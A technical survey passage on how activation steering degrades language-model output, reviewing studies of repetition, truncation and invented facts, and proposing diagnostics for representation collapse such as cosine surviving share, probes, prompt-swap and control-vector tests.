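| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Repetition rose even though every run penalized repeated words. The runs in the two middle rows edited about the same number of tokens but did different amounts of damage to the text, so the damage depends on where the edits fall as well as how many there are.

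### Repetition and truncation in Llama 3.1 8B

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, is the most direct study of how steered text fails. It steers Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on seven behaviours relevant to alignment and examines the model's open-ended answers. It sorts the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and defines a quantitative criterion for each.

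Studies use very different criteria for repetition and truncation. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) counts a loop when an agent repeats a phrase or sentence three times, and a truncation when its output stops mid-sentence and never recovers. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a loop when the same 30-gram (30 consecutive tokens) appears at least 20 times. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses "truncation" for text that reaches the length limit while the end-of-text token is still very improbable. A text that loops until it reaches the limit could count as repetition in one study and truncation in another, so their collapse rates aren't comparable.

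In the workshop study, collapse began abruptly under certain conditions, as expected from the feedback model. Some behaviours were more vulnerable than others, and steering towards a behaviour could be safer or riskier than steering away from it, so steering strength alone doesn't determine when the text fails.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the answers. Coherence consistently fell at smaller steering strengths, and more steeply, when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. They suggest that amplification pushes the model towards text it rarely writes. Overlap between the persona vectors and the common mean direction could also explain the difference, but only if the overlap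 had the same sign for all six personas.

In the workshop study, applying the vector only to early tokens reduced collapse while keeping the steering effective. The invented model suggests why this could work, since its share of concept words falls back to 2%, even from 96%, when s returns to 0. In a real model, the early words stay in the context and can keep influencing the text after the steering stops. If the context's influence were much stronger, though, a loop that had already started would also continue after the steering stopped.

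*A Coin Flip Per Token* seems to contradict this result, but the difference can be explained by how many texts each method steered. In its experiments steering Llama 3.1 8B towards fear, steering a random half of the tokens had about twice the effect of steering a leading window of 32 positions. The window method steered only a random half of the texts, so its effect on those texts must have been about as large as that of steering random tokens.

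### Damage that benchmarks miss

In Qwen2.5-7B, steering made the text incoherent before it lowered the usual benchmark scores much. Izawa and colleagues report that MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of their original values for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, declined modestly and only at larger strengths. Perplexity rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence was much worse in one of them.

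MMLU probably misses the problem because each answer is a single letter, so errors can't build up. Perplexity can miss it because repetition is easy to predict. A loop in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of only 1.05.

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) raised the steering strength tenfold and observed both repetitive and broken text. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B became repetitive, and its perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6. The base Llama-3.2 3B produced broken text, and its perplexity rose from 14.9 to about 1,870. A fall in perplexity isn't enough to show that text is repetitive, because perplexity also fell in the base Gemma-2 2B, from 29.8 to 5.0, and Jeong classifies that model's output as coherent.

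Damage can also go unnoticed when an intervention produces the intended behaviour. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), strong edits to later layers of Qwen 3.5-2B reliably switched its output from English to Chinese but made it increasingly repetitive. Raj found that steering settings chosen to protect certain benchmarks could still harm abilities those benchmarks didn't cover.

### Invented facts, then loops

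Summaries are a good test of steered text because they can be checked against their source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized chats, news stories and scientific papers. Summary quality dropped substantially in every model at steering strengths above 2 or below −2.

The models first invented facts that suited the steering target, more often when steered on sentiment than on a style such as readability. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. Toxicity vectors did the most damage. The quality of Llama 8B's text fell sharply above a strength of 1, and the text often ended in loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues link this to safety training, which the vector has to override. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the article at strengths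 where smaller ones did not.

A summary that adds cheerful made-up facts to a real article still depends on the article, so the made-up facts don't look like a sign of representation collapse. The repetitive loops might be one, but strong steering can also cause loops by concentrating probability on a few tokens without merging hidden states.

As text breaks down, it eventually stops showing even the intended trait. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores generally rose at low strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steeply throughout. Steering vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths, so some of the damage may come from noise in the vector.

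Feedback makes failure more likely, but models occasionally recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B returned to its task partway through an answer, with the steering still on, in 3.8% of cases, compared with under 1% for smaller models.

### Why repetition doesn't prove representation collapse

Unedited models loop too. Pipis and colleagues gave reasoning models problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest, and sampled at low temperature, so that the models nearly always chose the most probable token. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Each repetition raised the probability that the model assigned to another repetition.

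Researchers disagree about whether loops come from repetition in the training text or from properties of the trained network (*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, 2026). *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues for several mechanisms and cites evidence that models produce repetition when their next-token predictions are uncertain. An edit could therefore trigger loops by making a model's predictions uncertain, even if its hidden states remain far apart.

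The key-value cache helps sustain loops even without steering. Du and Tanaka-Ishii weakened the most persistent directions in the cached values of Qwen3-4B-Base during generation. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of 1,000-token texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. Weakening random directions helped less. *LoopGuard* (2026) also treats repetition as attention reinforcing itself through the cache.

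Representation collapse could still cause some loops. Pipis and colleagues prove a result about a learner that can't tell several contexts apart. Suppose there are five contexts, each with a different correct next step, and the training data takes the correct step 70% of the time and repeats an earlier statement 30% of the time. The learner's best strategy is to give each of the five steps a probability of 14% and the repetition 30%. If it always picks the most probable option, it repeats itself every time. A large edit also makes contexts hard to tell apart, but the proof concerns a model that couldn't distinguish them during training. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an edited model won't necessarily distribute probability this way.

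Similar hidden states within a looping text are also weak evidence, because repeated words naturally produce similar states. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that an unedited model's next-token probabilities varied along far fewer dimensions once the model began to loop.

To link the two kinds of collapse, researchers would need to compare the hidden states from different prompts before any repetition begins. They could measure 1 − cos between the prompts' normalized states at the first reply token, at several steering strengths, and check whether loops later appear at the strengths where this difference falls to zero. They could also take a text that has started to loop, remove the edit and recompute the cache from the words alone. If the unedited model keeps looping, the words are enough to sustain the loop, although the edit may still have started it.

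## How to diagnose collapse in an intervened model

To diagnose collapse, a researcher has to show that hidden states that differ in the unedited model become nearly identical after the edit. To attribute bad output to collapse, they also have to show that the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt and that other kinds of damage don't explain the bad output. The procedure below is for interventions that add a vector to the hidden states, and it requires access to those states.

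### Prompts and text

A test for collapse starts with about 100 unrelated prompts that have different one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The opposite of hot is", so that similar outputs can't all be correct.

A diagnosis should compare hidden states on the same text at every intervention strength. A steered model writes different words at each strength, and repeated words produce similar hidden states by themselves. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in fine-tuned models by running every version of a model on the same 12,000 prompts with fixed replies, and measuring prompt, early-reply and late-reply tokens separately. For a steered model, a fixed reply of about 50 tokens after each prompt would be enough.

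Similarities are best calculated in 32-bit arithmetic. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a cosine of 0.9985 rounds to exactly 1 and two distinct states look identical. Running the model in 32-bit as well shows whether rounding inside it has erased any differences.

### Sweeping the strength

It helps to choose strengths by relative edit size, for example ρ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 100, and to run each with both signs, since overlap with the common mean can make their effects differ. The largest setting is a positive control. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a large enough strength causes collapse, so a measure that doesn't detect collapse at the largest setting can't be trusted at lower ones.

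It helps to record ρ for every token and report the median, because a few very long states can distort the mean. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a mean norm of 1577 for prompt tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. Adding a vector of length 1000 at right angles to a state that long would make the state 1.18 times as long, but they measured an average ratio of 1.57, which corresponds to a state of length 830 or so. They attribute the gap to the shorter states at generated positions, although they took the measurement on the prompt. An unusually long state at the first token is a more likely cause. For instance, 19 states of length 830 and one of 15,800 have a mean length of about 1580. The ρ for an ordinary prompt token would then be about 1.2, twice the 0.6 calculated from the mean norm.

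### A study of relative edit size across layers

*Steering the Language Axis* reports the largest sweep of this kind, with about 1.32 million generated texts from seven models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. To switch the output between English, Chinese and Spanish, the study found the main direction of variation at each layer that best separated two languages, then added multiples of the average distance between them along that direction. It recorded ρ at each layer and strength, along with the language of the output, repetition and entropy.

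Many edits that switched the language had a fairly small ρ, while larger values more often came with unstable or degenerate text. The study compared its vectors with difference-of-means vectors in Qwen 3.5-2B at the same ρ rather than the same α. Its vectors switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 11.2% and 25.2% for the difference-of-means vectors. Since the edits were equally large, the gap must come from their directions.

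The study also tracked failure across the full depth of the models, in 20 combinations of model and steering direction. Strong edits to late layers caused some form of failure in all 20 combinations, with a median onset about three quarters of the way through the model. The final layer was a clear outlier in only 12 of them.

Late layers could be fragile because fewer layers add to the hidden state after the edit, so the added vector makes up more of the final state. But in Granite-4.1-8B, strong edits also tended to have a larger ρ in later layers, which could explain part of this fragility. Comparing layers at equal ρ would separate these effects.

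The study did not compare the hidden states of different prompts, so it can't show how many of these failures were due to collapse. For example, in a test on 200 science questions, moderate steering towards Chinese lowered Qwen 3.5-2B's accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. But 92.5% of the 174 replies with a valid final answer were correct, so most of the drop was due to formatting. Under strong steering, every reply contained Chinese and none had a valid answer. That could mean that the model had lost information about the question, or only that it could no longer finish an answer.

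### Reading the states

The diagnosis uses the states after the first normalization that follows the edit, because these are the input to the next layer. For each strength, the surviving share is 1 − c̄ between the last-token states of different prompts, divided by the unedited value at the same layer.

The norms provide a check on the code. If the states have equal lengths and the vector is at right angles to the differences between them, the surviving share at this first normalization is

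surviving share = (‖h‖ / ‖h′‖)²

If adding the vector makes the states 1.57 times as long, 1 − cos between them should fall to about 41% of its original value. If the measured value is far from this, the vector points partly along the differences between prompts, the norms vary a lot, or the code reads the states in the wrong place.

Collapse can also develop after the edited layer, so it helps to repeat the measurement at every later layer and at the final normalization. If the surviving share rises with depth, later layers are enlarging the remaining differences.

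The hidden state at later tokens also matters for diagnosis. *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) tracked one coordinate of the hidden state while steering a model in 36 combinations of direction, strength and temperature. The change in repetition correlated at 0.84 with the change in this coordinate at later tokens, but only at 0.20 with the immediate change. Measuring only the edited layer and token could therefore miss most of what affects the text.

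For tokens within one prompt, it helps to calculate the measures with and without the first token, because its massive activation can dominate them. Liu, Chen and colleagues also take cosines before and after centring, because a shift in the mean can dominate the raw value. For an edited model, centring should use the unedited mean, because the edited states' own mean includes the added vector. If the cosine rises sharply after this subtraction but the surviving share stays high, the edit has shifted all the states in a common direction without merging them.

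The mean pairwise cosine can also hide a mixture of merged and distinct prompts. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), which concerns training, adds the standard deviation and 95th percentile of the pairwise cosines. The 5th percentile is more useful here because it approaches 1 only when nearly all pairs have merged, while the 95th can approach 1 when only a small group of prompts has merged.

High similarity also needs a baseline. *MetaSteer* (2026) analyzed 29,484 segments from steered responses. Similarity of position stayed high whether the segments were grouped by instruction, concept or genre, and shuffling them changed it little. The similarity was therefore weak evidence of how the responses were organized.

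### Uncertainty

The 4,950 pairs from 100 prompts are not independent, because each prompt appears in 99 of them. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling prompts, not pairs. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for one of their text measures, the 95% interval widened from 79–93% to 77–97%.

*SADL* (2026) tests for collapse in training by pairing each run with a healthy run that has the same random seed and resampling 10,000 times. It counts a drop in effective rank only if the one-sided 95% interval for the ratio of the run's effective rank to the healthy run's lies entirely below 1. For steering, the healthy reference is the unedited model on the same prompts. This test can show that a drop is real but not that it is serious, because with enough prompts even a 2% loss would pass. A report also needs to give the fraction of effective rank that remains.

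### Removing the injected direction

A low surviving share can mean that the added vector is much larger than the original differences or that later layers have replaced them. To tell which, one can divide each edited state by its length before applying the learned gain, remove its component along v, and examine two properties of the remainder.

The first is its length, which measures how much of the state can still carry information about the prompt. In the ten-state example, this length falls to 0.10 at ρ = 10.

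The second is how much the remainders of different prompts point in the same direction. Adding v doesn't change the remainders, so right after the edit their cosines should match those of the unedited states with their components along v removed. If they don't, there is a bug. If the remainders at later layers are short but still point in different directions, the vector is much larger than the differences between prompts. If they are long and all point the same way, the later layers have added nearly the same update for every prompt.

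### Testing what a probe can recover

One way to check for collapse is to train a linear probe on normalized states from the unedited model to identify the prompt's topic or an earlier token, then apply it unchanged to the edited states. The next step is to train a new probe on the edited states. Testing both probes on prompts not used for training prevents them from scoring well by memorization alone.

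The original, unchanged probe approximates the later layers better than the new probe does, because their weights are also fixed. If the original probe fails while the new one succeeds, the information is still present but has shifted or shrunk. To distinguish the two, one can refit only the original probe's constant terms, which corrects for a shift, and record the gap between its top two scores as well as its accuracy. Shrinking narrows this gap even if the top answer stays correct. If both probes fail, the edit or the later layers may have destroyed the information, or it may be in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

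Success with a new probe is not evidence against collapse. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested how well intermediate states in an unedited Gemma-2-2B predict the answers to geography prompts. Applying the model's own final normalization and output matrix gave at most 28% accuracy, while adding a small trained network before these two steps gave 100%. A trained probe can fully recover information even when it is not in a form that the existing weights turn into the right answer.

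*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* ran a related test on three small models. For each steered state, it searched the vocabulary for the token whose ordinary state was closest. None matched exactly, so the steered states were off-distribution, but they still carried the prompt: the closest tokens mostly reproduced it, even at high strengths. However, the test can't show whether the next layer could still use the differences between states, because it measured distances before normalization, and adding a vector doesn't shrink those.

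Billa's test for unstable layers can be adapted to measure how strongly the output still responds to small changes in edited states. The original test adds small random vectors to a state, each 1% as long as the state, and divides the resulting change in the logits by the length of the vector. The adapted test would do the same to edited states but keep the vectors at 1% of the unedited length. If normalization were the only cause of a weaker response, the response would fall roughly in proportion to the increase in the states' length. A much larger fall would mean that the later layers have also become less responsive.

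### The prompt-swap test

The prompt-swap test measures how much the output still depends on the prompt. It applies the same edit to the model on two unrelated prompts and calculates the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. It then averages this distance over all pairs of prompts and compares the result with the same average for the unedited model. The test uses the full probabilities because sampled words can match or differ by chance.

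The test compares the model's probabilities under two prompts, at the first reply token and again after a fixed reply prefix. Because the prefix is the same for both prompts, any difference in the probabilities at the later positions must come from the prompts themselves.

The test also needs the distribution that the steering vector alone would give, which follows from the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived:

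q = softmax(Norm(v)Wᵀ)

For negative strengths, use −v. The distance of each prompt's distribution from q shows how close the model is to the limit:

| Distance between prompts | Distance from q | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The added vector alone determines the output |
| Near 0 | Large | The output ignores the prompt, but later layers still affect it |
| Large | Large | The output still depends on the prompt |

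The remaining combination is impossible. If two distributions are each within 0.1 of q, they are within 0.2 of each other.

Measuring how far each output has moved from its unedited version is not enough to diagnose collapse. Billa measures collateral damage as the KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs on 50 unrelated prompts. This gauges general damage well, but it would be high whether every prompt led to the same wrong word or each led to a different one. Only in the first case would the output have stopped depending on the prompt.

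### Control edits

If the damage comes from the loss of differences between hidden states, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector should do about as much damage. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal to the states' common mean, so each one needs to be adjusted to have the same overlap with the mean as the steering vector. Otherwise the two vectors could shrink differences by different amounts at the same ρ.

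Many random vectors make a better control than one, because random vectors are not always harmless. In *Steering the Language Axis*, a steering vector at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while a random vector of equal length left it at 2.7%. But in some larger Qwen models, random vectors also pushed Chinese text noticeably towards English. Azizi and colleagues also showed, with their sharp directions, that vectors of equal length can do different amounts of damage.

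One test is to rescale each edited state to its original norm. This doesn't change its direction, so the surviving share after the first normalization must stay the same. Any differences in later layers come from later updates, which turn a shorter state more. If rescaling changes the output a lot, the shared direction at the edited layer doesn't fully explain the collapse.

One way to diagnose collapse is to save the hidden states from an unedited run on the same text and write them back at a layer after the edit. Restoring every position must return the normal output, so this case checks the code. Restoring only the prompt positions gives later layers normal keys and values for the prompt but leaves the last position edited. If the output then depends on the prompt again, the edit had damaged the information that attention could retrieve from those positions. At very large edit strengths,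 restoring the prompt positions should not bring back this dependence, because editing the last position is enough to cause collapse.

Another version subtracts αv just before the final normalization. This leaves h + R(α), the original state plus the later layers' updates. If the prompts become distinguishable again, the added vector was masking differences that were still in the residual stream. If the outputs differ between prompts but are still wrong, the later layers have probably added bad updates. This version needs 32-bit arithmetic throughout, since rounding at lower precision could erase these differences before the subtraction.

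### An invented case in which raw cosine misleads

Suppose a researcher edits the same model at layer 3 in one run and layer 20 in another. The numbers here are invented, but the cosines follow the formulas for a vector at right angles to the states. In the unedited model, the average distance between the next-token distributions of different prompts is 0.85.

| | Edit at layer 3 | Edit at layer 20 |
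|---|---|---|
| ρ | 3 | 1 |
| Mean cosine without the edit | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Mean cosine with the edit | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Surviving share of 1 − cos | 10% | 50% |
| Length of the remainder without v | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of a new probe | 99% | 99% |
| Distance between prompts' outputs | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Distance from q | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The edit at layer 3 does more damage than the edit at layer 20, even though it leaves a lower raw cosine (0.92). It removes nine tenths of the original difference between states, and the prompt then has almost no effect on the output. At layer 20, the states were nearly parallel before the edit, and the later weights are fitted to differences that small. Half of the difference survives, and the output still depends strongly on the prompt. The new probe can't be used to distinguish the two edits, because it can magnify whatever differences remain.

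### Checking the generated text

Free generation should come only after these measurements, and the texts compared should be of equal length. To keep lengths equal, Herbster and colleagues restricted nearly all their measures to the first 50 tokens. In their compassion experiments, adding a fixed vector at high strengths lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

Simple loop detectors can miss a lot of repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a detector that flags very short texts, a word repeated six times in a row, or 21 identical characters in a row. When they amplified three features together in Qwen3-1.7B, it flagged nothing, although the variety of words had fallen to 35% of the unedited level and every text repeated at least one five-word phrase or had low variety. Comparing the variety of words with that of unedited replies to the same prompts catches this kind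 of repetition. Entropy doesn't replace a repetition measure. In *Steering the Language Axis*, strong late edits towards English made the output of Qwen 3.5-2B both repetitive and low in entropy, while edits towards Chinese could make it very repetitive without the same fall in entropy.

### Signatures of four failures

The table gives the results expected when each failure occurs alone. These predictions follow from the mechanisms in earlier sections, but nobody has tested the full set on one model.

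| Test | Collapse | Off-distribution damage | Attention disruption | Repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving share after the next normalization | Near zero, unless collapse develops later | Can be high | Can be high | High before the loop starts |
| Unchanged probe for the prompt, at the last position | Fails or has tiny score gaps | Can fail because states have shifted | Works at the edited layer, fails later | Works at the first reply token |
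| Distance between prompts' outputs | Near zero | Large, with wrong answers | Small if the answer depends on earlier tokens | Normal at first, may shrink in the loop |
| Random vector with equal ρ and overlap | Similar damage | Can do much less | Can do much less | Can cause fewer loops |
| Attention weights from the unedited run | Little recovery | Little recovery | Substantial recovery | Little effect on an existing loop |
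| Edit removed and cache recomputed from the generated text | Dependence on the prompt returns | Normal predictions return | Retrieval returns | The loop can continue |

One edit can cause several of these failures, so the table is most useful at the lowest strength that clearly breaks the output. If the surviving share and the distance between prompts' outputs have fallen together by that strength, and random vectors cause the same drops, collapse is the best explanation.

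### Studies that measured both states and text

No published study appears to have both compared the hidden states of different prompts and examined the generated text in the same edited model. You and colleagues came close by measuring effective rank and answer quality, but they computed effective rank over the tokens within a prompt. Herbster and colleagues measured the length and cross-entropy of the text and how far steering moved the states, but not how similar the states became to one another.

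Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen provide the most informative comparison. They edited Qwen3-1.7B in three ways that changed each hidden state by about the same amount: suppressing one feature, suppressing three features together, or adding one of 50 random vectors.

| | One feature | Three features | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited length ÷ original length | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Cosine with the original state | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
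| Variety of words, relative to unedited text | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Texts with meaningless placeholder codes | 1 of 90 | 7 of 72 | 6 of 2,400 |

With the random vectors, the replies often changed in content but still addressed the task. Suppressing three features sometimes left the outline of a recipe with codes such as "Vc. 100+" where the content should be. The contrast was sharper in Gemma-2-2B, where amplifying three features ruined 58.3% of replies to ordinary requests, compared with 1.7% for random vectors of equal length.

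Each of the three edits to Qwen would leave roughly 40–44% of the original 1 − cos between prompts, according to the squared-length formula. This is an estimate, because feature directions may lie partly along the differences between prompts. But if it is about right, collapse at the edited layer can't explain why one edit produced so many more placeholder codes than another. The prompt-swap test, run on these three edits, would show whether the texts with placeholder codes had also stopped depending on the prompt.
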